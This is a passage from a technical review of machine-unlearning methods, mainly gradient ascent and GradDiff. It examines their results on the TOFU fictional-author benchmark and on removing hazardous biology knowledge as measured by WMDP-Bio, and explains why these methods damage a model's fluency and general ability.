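Kurmanji and colleagues have more direct evidence. They used a classifier's loss on an image to guess whether the classifier had unlearned that image or had never been trained on it. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. After SCRUB had driven up the error on a group of deleted images, the guesses were right 78.0% of the time. When the researchers went back to an earlier checkpoint, where the error was closer to the error on similar unseen images, this fell to 58.7%, not far from the 54.0% for a retrained model.

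This leak matters much less for hazardous biology, because a developer can announce what they removed. Kurmanji and colleagues likewise try to match a retrained model's error only when the goal is privacy, and maximise error when the goal is to remove unwanted behaviour.

### TOFU and its fictional authors

Removing a real person's data from a language model is hard to test, because researchers rarely know everything the training data contained about that person. Maini and colleagues avoided this problem by using fictional people. They had GPT-4 write 20 question-and-answer pairs about each of 200 invented authors, based on assigned details such as birthplace, year of birth and genre. They then trained Llama-2-7B and the smaller Phi-1.5 on all 4,000 pairs, and tried to remove what the models had learned about 2, 10 or 20 of the authors.

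Because the models had learned about these authors only in fine-tuning, retraining was cheap. Maini and colleagues could fine-tune a reference model on the remaining authors alone and compare it with the unlearned one. They used two measures:

- **Forget quality** is based on how each model rates right and wrong answers about the forgotten authors. For each question, the software divides the average probability of several wrong answers by the probability of a reworded correct answer. A statistical test then compares the distribution of these ratios in the unlearned model with that in the reference model. The result is a p-value, and a value above 0.05 means that the test cannot reliably tell the two models apart.
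- **Model utility** combines nine scores, covering the remaining fictional authors, real authors and general facts about the world. It is a harmonic mean, so one score near zero brings the whole measure close to zero.

GradDiff was one of four baselines, alongside gradient ascent alone, gradient ascent with a KL term, and training the model to reply that it doesn't know. None of them worked well. When the task was to forget two authors, the models retained their utility, but forget quality stayed below 0.001 on Phi-1.5 and never exceeded 0.01 on Llama-2-7B. Doubling the training on Phi-1.5 did not raise any method's forget quality above 0.05.

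When models had to forget more authors, some reached high forget quality but became unusable. Some produced gibberish after only two passes through the forget set. The damage itself can cause high forget quality, because a model that writes gibberish may give right and wrong answers similarly low probabilities, which can produce the same ratios as the reference model.

GradDiff did better than gradient ascent alone, so the retain data helped. But when Maini and colleagues used it to remove information about ten fictional authors from Llama-2-7B, the model's answers about the remaining fictional authors also got much worse. Its answers about real authors deteriorated less, and its answers about general facts hardly changed.

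Maini and colleagues chose the four methods, all simple and popular, as baselines for other researchers to improve on. They called all four weak and concluded that none had achieved effective unlearning. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) introduced NPO to address the same failure to balance forgetting with utility. But *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) still describes methods built on gradient ascent and descent as the most direct and widely used.

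### From invented facts to a field of biology

Maini and colleagues split real-world unlearning into finding the right data to forget and then forgetting it. TOFU tests only the second step, because it supplies the forget and retain sets. A developer removing hazardous biology knowledge has to do both steps.

The knowledge to be removed is also different. The models in TOFU had been trained on 20 known question-and-answer pairs about each author shortly before unlearning. Maini and colleagues expected most removal requests to concern information that is rare in the training data, and they were optimistic about removing facts that appear only a few times. Knowledge of virology is neither rare nor traceable to a short list of documents.

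There is also no easily obtained reference model that knows everything except hazardous biology. TOFU's forget-quality test can fail a model that has become far more wrong than the reference model, but a low WMDP-Bio score can't show whether a model has forgotten too much.

Maini and colleagues observe that unlearning in TOFU requires a kind of overfitting, since the model should change its answers about one author and keep its answers about every other author the same, but forgetting hazardous biology has to extend well beyond the texts in the forget set. GradDiff damaged the model's answers about the fictional authors it was supposed to keep, even though the authors had little to do with one another. Hazardous and ordinary biology share concepts and vocabulary, which probably makes them harder to separate.

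Finally, the forget set is much larger. Jang and colleagues caused substantial damage by using plain gradient ascent on 128 passages, a total of 25,600 tokens. The biology forget set that Che and colleagues used could contain up to 32 times as many tokens. Che and colleagues used a larger model, and GradDiff has a retain term. Both should help, but the retain term did not prevent serious damage in TOFU.

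## Why does gradient ascent damage the rest of the model?

Gradient ascent damages the rest of the model because the loss it raises has no upper limit and because it changes parameters that the model also uses for everything else. GradDiff's retain term counteracts some of the damage, but mainly on text that resembles the retain set.

### A loss with a floor but no ceiling

Cross-entropy loss can't fall below zero, which limits how far ordinary training can lower it, but there is no upper limit on how far gradient ascent can raise it. Each time the probability of the true next token falls by a factor of ten, the loss rises by about 2.3, whatever the probability was before. A cut from 0.5 to 0.05 changes what the model writes, while a cut from one in a billion to one in ten billion makes no difference a user would notice, yet both raise the loss by the same 2.3 and so count equally in training.

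A model that gave each of 50,000 tokens the same probability would have a loss of about 10.8. A model can only reach a loss above 60, as in the experiment by Yao, Xu and Liu, by giving the true tokens much lower probabilities than that. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) points out that it can do this by lowering the score of the true token or by raising the scores of others.

The forget loss also doesn't specify what the model should write instead. Peleg and colleagues found that models trained with GradDiff and similar methods answered questions about the forgotten topic with gibberish or harmful fabrications.

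### The push on a single token

A language model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each one and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials.

*Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (Cha, Cho and colleagues, 2024) derives how gradient ascent acts on the logits. If the true token has probability p, ascent pushes its logit down with a strength of 1 − p and pushes every other token's logit up with a strength equal to that token's probability. Ordinary training pushes each logit with the same strength in the opposite direction.

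| Probability of the true token (p) | Loss, −ln(p) | Push on its logit (1 − p) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.1 |
| 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.75 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.99 |

For each target token, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the token's logit has magnitude 1 − p, where p is the probability the model assigns to that token. In ordinary training, descent raises p, so the gradient shrinks as the model learns the token. Because ascent lowers p, the gradient instead grows towards 1 and stays there, so it is largest for tokens the model has already forgotten.

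The same formula implies that ascent initially pushes hardest on the words the model is least able to predict. If the model knows a fact well and gives the right word a probability of 0.9, the initial push on that word is only 0.1. If it gives the right word a probability near 0, the push is close to 1, even though the model has nothing to forget.

The upward pushes also cause problems. Suppose the true token has a probability of 0.01 and the only alternatives have 0.60, 0.30 and 0.09. If one step changes each logit by exactly the strength of its push, the new probabilities are about 0.002, 0.68, 0.25 and 0.06. Because the true token's probability was already so low, the step mainly moved probability from the two less likely alternatives to the most likely one. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect and finds that it gets worse as the true token becomes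 less likely. The effect may help explain why models often repeat the same words after gradient ascent.

### Why the push reaches ordinary language

The forget loss averages over all the tokens in a text. In a paper on a dangerous virus, most of those tokens are ordinary words, grammar and general biology, and GradDiff applies the same formula to them as to the few that carry hazardous information. The model uses the same parameters for every text, so a step that makes "protein" less likely after a certain phrase in a hazardous paper will probably do so in a harmless paper too.

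*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* gives a similar explanation, and adds that gradient ascent doesn't reverse the steps of the original training. The parameters at each point in training depended on everything the model had learned up to then, so gradient ascent on one set of texts after training doesn't produce the model that would have resulted from training without them.

Some forget texts do more harm than others. *Confess What You Know* (2026) runs gradient ascent on a mix of text that a model had memorised and text it had never seen, then measures how much each contributes to the rise in retain loss. The unseen text caused most of the damage because its gradient overlapped far more with the retain gradient. A plausible reason is that a model predicts memorised text partly from specific facts, which ascent can target, but can predict unseen text only from its general knowledge of the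 language.

If this also holds for biology, whole research papers make a poor forget set. A model will have memorised few of them word for word, and it predicts much of their text from its general knowledge of English and biology.

GradDiff can damage even a model's spelling. After Peleg and colleagues used it to make a model forget the Challenger disaster, they asked the original and unlearned models which letter is the first to appear a second time in the word "Challenger". The original model correctly answered L, but the unlearned model answered S, which isn't in the word.

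### Measuring the effect on forgotten and retained data

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, introduce a measure of how each step of unlearning affects different data. They call it the gradient effect, or G-effect:

G-effect = (gradient of the loss on the data of interest) · (gradient of the unlearning objective)

The dot denotes the dot product. Each training step moves the parameters against the gradient of the training objective, so a negative G-effect means that the step raises the loss on the data of interest. A higher loss is desirable on the forget data but harmful on all other data.

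For plain gradient ascent, the G-effect is −|g_f|² on the forget data and −(g_f·g_r) on the retained data, where g_f and g_r are the gradients on the forget and retained data. Both values are negative whenever the two gradients point partly in the same direction.

Wang and colleagues tracked the G-effect on the forget data and the retained data while they used about 60 steps of gradient ascent to make Llama-2-7B forget ten of TOFU's fictional authors. On the forget data, it fell from about zero to roughly −350,000. On the retained data, it followed a curve of similar shape and size, so the damage was about as large as the forgetting, or larger. Most of the damage happened between steps 20 and 40. Both values later returned towards zero because each step added less damage, but the earlier damage remained.

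The effect was much larger in the first third of the model's layers than in the rest. Wang and colleagues interpret this as damage to general knowledge, which they associate with the early layers.

They attribute the damage to what they call inverse confidence. The gradient of ln(p) equals 1/p times the gradient of p, and 1/p rose above 10¹⁷ at around step 30. On its own, this number is misleading because the gradient of p shrinks in proportion to p and cancels it, leaving a factor of 1 − p, which never exceeds 1. But it does show how improbable the forget text had become while training was still pushing its probability down.

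The G-effect is also an approximation that assumes small steps, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the loss can be a misleading measure of what a model knows. They tested GradDiff's retain loss with NPO rather than gradient ascent. In that test, both the retain loss and the KL term helped preserve performance on the retained data, and the KL term had the stronger effect.

### How fast the model drifts from its starting point

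The constant push suggests that ascent should move a model away from its starting point at a steady speed. *Negative Preference Optimization* contains a proof of this for a simple case. After t steps with learning rate η on n forget examples, the distance from the starting point is proportional to:

η · t ÷ √n

NPO's updates shrink as the model forgets, so the distance grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, t. Ignoring constants, going from 100 steps to 1,000 multiplies the distance by ten under gradient ascent but by only about 1.5 under NPO.

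The proof needs several assumptions:

- The model is a logistic regression, which computes one weighted sum of its inputs and chooses between two classes.
- There are no more forget examples than parameters.
- The forget examples are almost at right angles to one another, so they share very little.
- The inputs and the starting parameters are limited in size.
- There is no retain term.

A language model is far more complicated than this, and biology papers have a lot in common. The distance in the theorem also reflects only how much the model's scores change on the forget examples. The result explains why ascent keeps going, but it doesn't show how much worse the model gets on other text.

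In *Stable Forgetting*, Garg, Saratchandran and colleagues (2025) analyse a more realistic network, the multilayer perceptron, which makes up a large part of a language model. They prove that if ascent drives the loss towards infinity, the logits must also grow without limit. Then either the weights in the last layer grow without limit or, if the inputs to that layer aren't bounded, the gradients become arbitrarily large at some steps.

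This proof, too, covers only pure ascent, but Garg and colleagues also ran an experiment in which adding a retain term didn't make training stable. When they applied GradDiff with LoRA to Phi-1.5 for 1,000 steps on TOFU, the size of the gradient reached about 100,000. In a version that limited the size of the weight changes, it stayed between about 10 and 100.

### What the retain term can repair

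The retain term does reduce the damage. In results that Garg and colleagues collected for Phi-1.5 on forgetting 20 TOFU authors, gradient ascent alone reduced the model's utility from 0.52 to 0.00, while GradDiff reduced it to 0.36.

The 1 − p formula suggests why the retain term protects only the abilities that the retain texts exercise. As the model gets worse at those texts, the probabilities of their true tokens fall and the retain term pushes harder to raise them again. The forget term's push on each token can't exceed β, so if β is modest, the two can balance on text like the retain set. But training can destroy an ability that such text doesn't exercise without increasing the retain loss.

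Peleg and colleagues found a striking example of this in the experiment on the Challenger disaster, when they used the older training set with its narrower retain text. The figures below are percentages of questions answered correctly:

| Questions | Original model | After GradDiff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retain questions used in training | 27.7 | 44.9 |
| New questions on similarly close topics | 36.0 | 13.6 |
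| Wording like the forget questions, unrelated subject | 36.0 | 6.0 |
| Words from the forget topic, unrelated meaning | 70.0 | 42.0 |
| General knowledge | 86.0 | 64.0 |

The model got better at the kinds of questions that the retain loss measured and worse at every other kind. A developer who tested it only on the retain set would have concluded that unlearning had improved it.

Accuracy in predicting encyclopedia text is a particularly poor measure of whether a chat model still works. Wikitext contains no user questions, instructions or conversations that require remembering earlier turns, so a model could still predict its articles well after losing much of its ability to hold a conversation. Che and colleagues found a serious loss of this kind of fluency in Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

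Adding more text of the same kind to the retain set may not help much. *RA²* (2026) describes a different unlearning method, tested with retain sets of 25 to 500 Wikitext passages. MMLU accuracy was 56.0% with 25 passages and 56.6% with 500, with no steady trend in between. The size of the set could matter more for GradDiff, as *LUME* suggests, but adding encyclopedia articles would still not add any conversations to it.

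A complete retain set would have to cover everything else the model can do. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) notes that developers often can't obtain one, and for WMDP it uses a mixture of harmless academic texts and Wikitext instead. The mixture covers the nearby science better than Wikitext alone, but it leaves out conversation.

The KL term has similar limits, because it also compares the models only on retain text. Wang and colleagues combined it with gradient ascent on Llama-2-7B, which had a utility of 0.63 before unlearning. Utility fell to 0.54 when they unlearned two authors and to zero when they unlearned ten or twenty.

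### Can careful tuning contain the damage?

Defenders of the method can reasonably reply that these are examples of bad settings. To keep the model from collapsing, developers can reduce β, lower the learning rate or stop early.

Wang and colleagues found that before about step 20, the gain in forgetting could outweigh the damage to the rest of the model. According to *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025), gradient ascent often works on small forget sets when training lasts only a few passes. The method in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) controls the instability by taking smaller steps on the forget set than on the retain set, which amounts to a β below 1.

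GradDiff can also remove memorised text with little harm to the rest of the model. Garg and colleagues cite results for unlearning passages that GPT-Neo-1.3B had memorised from its training data. After full fine-tuning with GradDiff, a measure of how easily the passages could be extracted fell from 67.6 to 2.2. Average accuracy on reasoning tests fell only from 49.8% to 48.4%, and the score on dialogue tasks rose from 11.5 to 12.7.

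But success depends heavily on the set-up. With GradDiff and LoRA on the same model, perplexity rose from 11.5 to 31.8. Cha and colleagues found that GradDiff with LoRA didn't make a smaller GPT-Neo model forget enough within 20 passes. When they trained for longer or raised the learning rate, the model lost much of its reasoning and dialogue ability. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) likewise reports that raising the learning rate or the forget weight makes a model forget more, but often breaks it.

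A more basic limitation of early stopping is that it can only select from the models that training passes through. In the TOFU experiments in *Negative Preference Optimization*, when the model had to forget two authors, forget quality under gradient ascent with a retain loss peaked at the sixth step, then deteriorated sharply. With ten or twenty authors, it never passed the 0.05 threshold, so no stopping point would have been good enough. The best time to stop also varied between cases without a clear pattern.

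*Crossing the Margin Cliff* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 unlearning methods on three sizes of Llama model, using the TOFU benchmark. In 41 of the 42 combinations of method and model size, the unlearned model still favoured the forgotten answers more than a model that had never learned them. The exception was GradDiff on the 8-billion-parameter model, whose general utility had collapsed.

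Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025), in *Ascent Fails to Forget*, test the defence most directly. They used ascent alone, and ascent followed by descent on the retain set, to unlearn images from small classifiers under many combinations of settings. Most runs either barely changed the model or broke it. Some runs appeared to work when only ten random images were being removed, but finding them required choosing the learning rate and stopping time after seeing the results.

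Their theory explains how a method can go wrong from the first step. In one example, a logistic regression has a feature that appears in a tenth of the forget examples and a tenth of the retain examples, and always points to the same answer. Retraining without the forget set would leave the weight on that feature unchanged, because the feature is just as common in the remaining data. But with β = 1, the ascent and descent terms cancel exactly for this feature. The usual penalty on large weights then drives its weight to zero, and stopping early reduces the harm but does not prevent it.

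Grammar and basic biology are similar to that feature because they are common in both hazardous and harmless papers. The cancellation will be less exact in a language model, and the theory covers only logistic regression and other very small examples. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* overstates the result by describing it as a proof about large networks with more parameters than they need.

Much of this evidence also comes from studies that measure success by how closely the unlearned model matches a retrained one, which is the wrong standard for hazardous biology. And developers can test saved checkpoints instead of guessing when to stop.

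Tuning can therefore limit the damage, but it can't guarantee a checkpoint that has forgotten enough and still works. Short, gentle runs have worked best on small forget sets, often of memorised passages or invented facts, not on a whole field like hazardous biology.

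## What did it do to an open model's hazardous biology knowledge?

GradDiff can bring an open model's score on hazardous biology down to the level of guessing. In the best-documented test, a comparison of eight unlearning methods by Che and colleagues, the model also lost nearly all of its ability to write. In several later papers, researchers tested GradDiff or plain gradient ascent on the same benchmark, usually as a baseline for their own methods, and most of these papers reported heavy damage too.

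### The design of the main comparison

Che and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model that Meta released in April 2024. They used each of the eight methods to train it on 1,600 biology passages and up to 1,600 Wikitext passages. They published all eight checkpoints from each method, 64 models in total.

The GradDiff training used LoRA with a rank of 256, a learning rate of 0.0001, a batch size of 32 and a forget weight β of 14. At that batch size, one pass through the forget set takes 50 steps.

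Their published figures are for the checkpoint with the highest unlearning score, so they show GradDiff at the best of eight stages of training.

### What GradDiff removed, and what else went with it

The table compares the original model with the best GradDiff checkpoint. The floor for the three multiple-choice tests is about 0.25, the score from random guessing. For MT-Bench it is 0.10, because scores start at 1 out of 10 and Che and colleagues divide them by 10. The last column gives the share of the original model's score above the floor that remained after unlearning. For MMLU, this is (0.52 − 0.25) ÷ (0.64 − 0.25), or about 69%.

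| Test | Original model | After GradDiff | Floor | Share of lead kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WMDP-Bio (hazardous biology) | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 69% |
| AGIEval (general ability) | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 44% |
| MT-Bench ÷ 10 (written answers) | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 4% |

The multiple-choice results show that the forgetting was at least partly selective. The model lost its whole lead on WMDP-Bio and kept more than two thirds of its lead on MMLU, so it didn't fail the biology questions merely because it had stopped working. A developer who looked only at these two tests would have thought GradDiff was usable, despite the drop on MMLU.

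The MT-Bench score of 0.13 rules that out, since it is barely above the lowest possible. Che and colleagues also read some of the model's output and concluded that its main problem was poor fluency. SCRUB had much the same effect on Zephyr-7B.

A damaged model may be able to answer multiple-choice exam questions even when it can't write a paragraph, because each question needs only one prediction, while a paragraph needs hundreds in a row. Each bad token also becomes part of the text that the model has to continue. If a model picks a nonsensical token 2% of the time, its chance of writing 200 tokens without one is 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 2%.

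Che and colleagues tried five kinds of adversarial prompt on the GradDiff model, and the best raised its accuracy on the biology questions only from 0.25 to 0.27. Further training raised it to 0.67. Two other methods, RMU and ELM, were less resistant to prompts, which brought accuracy to 0.34 and 0.38. But several methods that left the model fluent resisted prompts about as well as GradDiff, so its resistance doesn't make up for the damage it did to the model.

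The results of an outside test roughly match these figures. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025) tested the last of the eight published GradDiff checkpoints, which may not be the one that Che and colleagues scored highest. The checkpoint correctly answered 27.4% of the WMDP-Bio questions, which is within the range expected from guessing, and 45.6% of the questions in tinyMMLU, a small sample of MMLU.

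Che and colleagues also used an unpublished test of dual-use biology (knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses) from the UK AI Security Institute. Across their models, scores on this test and WMDP-Bio had a correlation of 0.64, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This is some evidence that a low WMDP-Bio score isn't specific to that test's questions. But a badly damaged model is likely to fail both tests, which would raise the correlation even if the tests measured different knowledge.

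### Working out the unlearning score

GradDiff's unlearning score was 0.17. The figures in the table are enough to reproduce it, starting with general ability, half of which is MT-Bench:

- Original model: 0.25 × 0.64 + 0.25 × 0.41 + 0.5 × 0.78 = 0.6525
- After GradDiff: 0.25 × 0.52 + 0.25 × 0.32 + 0.5 × 0.13 = 0.275
- Drop in general ability: 0.6525 − 0.275 = 0.3775
- Drop in WMDP-Bio accuracy: 0.70 − 0.25 = 0.45
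- Unlearning score: (0.45 − 0.3775) ÷ (0.70 − 0.25) ≈ 0.16

The small difference from 0.17 comes from rounding in the published table.

GradDiff removed all the hazardous biology knowledge that WMDP-Bio could detect, so it would have scored 1.00 if nothing else had changed. The losses on MMLU and AGIEval together lowered the score by about 0.12, and the loss on MT-Bench lowered it by another 0.72. If the model had kept its fluency but still had the other losses, it would have scored 0.88.

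The result therefore depends on how much weight a developer gives to fluency. If all three general tests counted equally, GradDiff would score about 0.36, still far below the methods that left the model fluent. If MT-Bench didn't count, GradDiff would score about 0.77, almost level with one of those methods, RMU+LAT. Half the weight on written answers seems reasonable for a chat model, and arguably too little, because few people would download one that can't hold a conversation.

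A completely ruined model that guessed on every multiple-choice test and got the minimum score on MT-Bench would have a general ability of 0.175 and an unlearning score of about −0.06. GradDiff's unlearning score of 0.17 is much closer to −0.06 than to the scores of the better methods.

Che and colleagues chose the checkpoint with the highest score of the eight, 0.17, so the drop in WMDP-Bio accuracy did not exceed the drop in general ability by more than about 0.08 (0.17 × 0.45) at any checkpoint. Stopping at an earlier one would therefore not have produced a model that had forgotten a lot of hazardous biology and could still write well. The model could have reached that state between two checkpoints, but only briefly.

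### How the other seven methods did

The other methods used the same base model, forget set and source of retain text. Most of them change the model's internal activations (the numbers that pass between its layers) instead of simply raising its loss on the forget set:

- **Representation rerouting (RR)**, also called circuit breaking, trains the model so that its activations on hazardous text point at right angles to their original direction.
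- **Erasure of Language Memory (ELM)** trains the model to respond to the hazardous topic as a model without the knowledge would.
- **PullBack & proJect (PB&J)** looks for changes to the activations that hurt performance on the forget set as much as possible while barely changing the model's output on a broad range of other text.
- **RMU** disturbs the activations on hazardous text and tries to preserve those on harmless text.
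- **RepNoise** makes the activations on harmful text resemble random noise.
- **RMU+LAT** adds an adversary to RMU that tampers with the activations on forget text during training.
- **Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR)** simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model, and trains the model to withstand the attack.

| Method | WMDP-Bio | MMLU | AGIEval | MT-Bench ÷ 10 | Unlearning score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
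| Original model | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.00 |
| RR | 0.26 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| ELM | 0.24 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| PB&J | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| RMU | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| RepNoise | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| RMU+LAT | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| GradDiff | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| TAR | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.09 |

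RR, ELM and RMU brought WMDP-Bio accuracy within about a point of GradDiff's, a difference too small to matter on a test of this size. RR lowered MT-Bench only from 0.78 to 0.76, so a model can do this badly on WMDP-Bio and still write well, without the collapse in fluency that GradDiff caused. TAR was the only method that did worse than GradDiff, and the only other one that left the model unable to write.

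None of LoRA, a heavy forget weight or gradient ascent can explain GradDiff's result on its own. RR and ELM also used LoRA, though with smaller ranks of 16 and 64. ELM weighted its forget term six times as heavily as its retain term, so a heavy forget weight isn't always destructive. RepNoise includes a gradient ascent term, so ascent isn't always destructive either, although Che and colleagues gave that term a weight of only 0.01.

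Several people on the paper had helped develop methods in the comparison, including ELM, RepNoise and RMU+LAT. They may have known more about tuning those methods than about tuning GradDiff. This probably had little effect on the overall ranking, because RR came first and none of its developers worked on the comparison. Slightly better tuning is also unlikely to explain a gap between 0.17 and 0.96.

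### Do other studies agree?

Other researchers have mostly tested GradDiff on WMDP-Bio and used only MMLU to check general ability. Their results are less informative about fluency, but they cover another model and different settings.

Bao, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Module-Aware Parameter-Efficient Machine Unlearning on Transformers*, removed hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge together from Zephyr-7B. They weighted the forget and retain losses equally (β = 1) and trained all the model's parameters for up to 150 steps with a batch size of 4. They also ran gradient ascent without a retain term, with the same batch size and learning rate. *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning* (2026) also tests gradient ascent and GradDiff on Zephyr-7B, mostly with the OpenUnlearning library's default settings. *GROM* includes a test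 on the same base model that Che and colleagues used.

| Study | Model | Method | WMDP-Bio | MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Che and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | GradDiff | 0.70 → 0.25 | 0.64 → 0.52 |
| *GROM* | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | GradDiff | 0.73 → 0.27 | 0.65 → 0.26 |
| Bao and colleagues | Zephyr-7B | GradDiff | 0.65 → 0.34 | 0.58 → 0.45 |
| Bao and colleagues | Zephyr-7B | Ascent alone | 0.65 → 0.27 | 0.58 → 0.41 |
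| *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning* | Zephyr-7B | GradDiff; ascent alone gave identical scores | 0.64 → 0.24 | 0.58 → 0.27 |

All of these runs sharply reduced WMDP-Bio accuracy and lowered MMLU by at least 12 points. The results otherwise vary a lot. On the same base model, MMLU after GradDiff was 0.52 in one study and 0.26 in another.

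The *GROM* run used a fixed recipe of 500 steps with a batch size of 4, and the model ended up scoring at chance on both MMLU and WMDP-Bio. Because it failed both, the result doesn't show that it lost hazardous biology knowledge in particular. With the same number of steps, NPO reached the same WMDP-Bio accuracy of 0.27 but kept MMLU at 0.51, so the length of training doesn't fully explain the drop to chance on MMLU.

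The summary score in *GROM* doesn't show how bad this outcome was. It is the average of a model's MMLU accuracy and the share of WMDP-Bio questions it gets wrong. GradDiff raised the original model's score from 0.46 to 0.50, but a model that guessed every answer on both tests would also score 0.50.

In the 2026 test on Zephyr-7B, the scores for ascent and GradDiff were suspiciously similar, matching to four decimal places on WMDP-Bio, MMLU and a selection of biology-related MMLU subjects. Two differently trained models would hardly ever do this if they were still answering the questions. The most likely explanation is that both had collapsed into choosing the same letter every time. NPO and RMU reduced MMLU to about 0.23 in the same experiment, although RMU kept it at 0.59 in Che and colleagues' tests. The 2026 test's settings probably caused the low scores, so the result is weak evidence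 against GradDiff itself.

The experiment by Bao and colleagues is more useful, because neither model collapsed completely and the comparison isolates the retain term, which is meant to protect general ability. The term's benefit was small. GradDiff kept MMLU four points higher than ascent alone, but it also forgot less, and its WMDP-Bio accuracy of 0.34 was still well above guessing. Ascent lost about 0.47 points of MMLU for each point of WMDP-Bio accuracy it removed, and GradDiff lost about 0.43. If that rate had held until GradDiff had forgotten as much as ascent, GradDiff would have lost about 16 points of MMLU, compared with 18 for ascent.

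These figures come from one run of each method, and a straight-line projection is crude. Unlearning cybersecurity knowledge probably also added to the damage. Still, the experiment gives little reason to think that GradDiff at equal weights solves plain ascent's problem.

*Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (2026) provides the main evidence on written answers besides MT-Bench. It scores models' responses for readability, specificity and logic. On WMDP-Bio, the original model scored 5.53, 3.45 and 3.64, respectively. After GradDiff, it scored 0.00 on all three, as it did after plain gradient ascent and after a variant with a KL term. This fits the collapse in fluency that Che and colleagues found and suggests that their result was not specific to MT-Bench.

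### How much does the verdict depend on the set-up?

Che and colleagues note that they studied only models derived from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and that other models may behave differently. The results on Zephyr-7B make it unlikely that GradDiff's problems are specific to Llama, but Zephyr-7B is older and of similar size. A larger model might be better able to lose one subject without losing others, but none of these experiments tested that.

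The forget weight is a more serious concern because, at β = 14, the retain term may have had little influence on the direction of each update. If the forget and retain gradients were equally long and had the cosine similarity of 0.40 that Xiao and colleagues found for cybersecurity, the combined update would point within about four degrees of pure gradient ascent. The retain gradient grows as the model gets worse at retain text, so the retain term must have regained some influence later. Even so, the test may be better evidence about nearly pure gradient ascent than about a balanced version of GradDiff.

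A lower weight may not fix the problem, though. Bao and colleagues used β = 1 and lost 13 points of MMLU accuracy while removing 31 points of WMDP-Bio accuracy. Che and colleagues used β = 14 and lost 12 points while removing 45. The models, learning rates and forget sets differed, so the comparison doesn't show that a heavier weight is better, but it does make it hard to blame β = 14 alone for GradDiff's poor results. We still need a test that trains one model with GradDiff at many values of β, brings each version to the same WMDP-Bio accuracy, and compares their MT-Bench scores.

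The amount of tuning is also uncertain. Che and colleagues adjusted the settings for every method but don't say how many combinations they tried. Most of the other studies had less reason to tune GradDiff thoroughly, because it was the baseline their own method was supposed to beat. Published results for GradDiff are therefore likely to be somewhat worse than a determined developer could achieve.

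The retain text may matter most. The retain set contained only Wikitext, so nothing in GradDiff's loss directly protected the model's ability to hold a conversation. RR and ELM stayed fluent with retain text from the same source, but their training on the forget set also changes the model much less drastically. GradDiff might have stayed more fluent with chat transcripts in the retain set, which Che and colleagues didn't try.

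*GRACE* (2026) provides some support for this idea with a rather different experiment. It compares three ways of choosing the forget and retain examples from a larger collection. For the biology part, the models were first trained on 20,000 medical instructions mixed with 200 WMDP-Bio questions, which had been rewritten as open-ended questions. Four unlearning methods, including GradDiff, were then each run for 200 steps to remove what the models had learned from those questions. A second part used material about Harry Potter instead.

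Utility combines three comparisons between the model's answers and the correct ones on questions held out from training. Averaged over both parts, GradDiff's utility on Llama-3.1-8B was 0.21 when the retain set consisted of the examples least similar to the forget set. It rose to 0.30 with a second selection method and to 0.46 with the paper's own method, which picks representative examples from many groups. The average forgetting score was at least 0.99 out of 1 in every case.

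GradDiff reached 0.46, which was as good as NPO with the same selection method and much better than RMU, at 0.27. This reverses the order of GradDiff and RMU in the main comparison. On the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, however, GradDiff never rose above 0.24, while NPO reached 0.45.

Better retain text may not fully explain the difference in utility. For the biology part on Llama-3.1-8B, the selection method with the worst utility found only 56% of the examples that belonged in the forget set, compared with 82% for the best. Ordinary medical examples probably filled the rest of the set, so GradDiff would have been training the model to get worse at the material the utility test covers. The models had also learned the 200 questions just before unlearning, so removing them is closer to forgetting TOFU's fictional authors than to removing a field of biology learned in pretraining.

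### Newer open models

The newest models with a published GradDiff test involving hazardous biology seem to be Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, both from 2024. Neither model's result is a standard WMDP-Bio accuracy score. A search found no tests on open models released in 2025 or 2026, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, though some may exist.

This gap matters because the models that developers now publish are much more capable than Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Many of them write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. GradDiff's damage to fluency could do even more harm in such a model, since an error early in the reasoning can spoil everything that follows. But a stronger model might also be damaged less by the same training. The published results don't show which effect would be larger.

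## Does it remove the dangerous knowledge and spare ordinary medicine?

The evidence that GradDiff can separate hazardous biology from ordinary medicine is weak. A model that scores 25% on WMDP-Bio after GradDiff may still have the knowledge but be unable to express it. In tests on medical data, GradDiff destroyed harmless knowledge close to its target, even when the retain set contained examples of that knowledge.

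### What a chance-level score can mean

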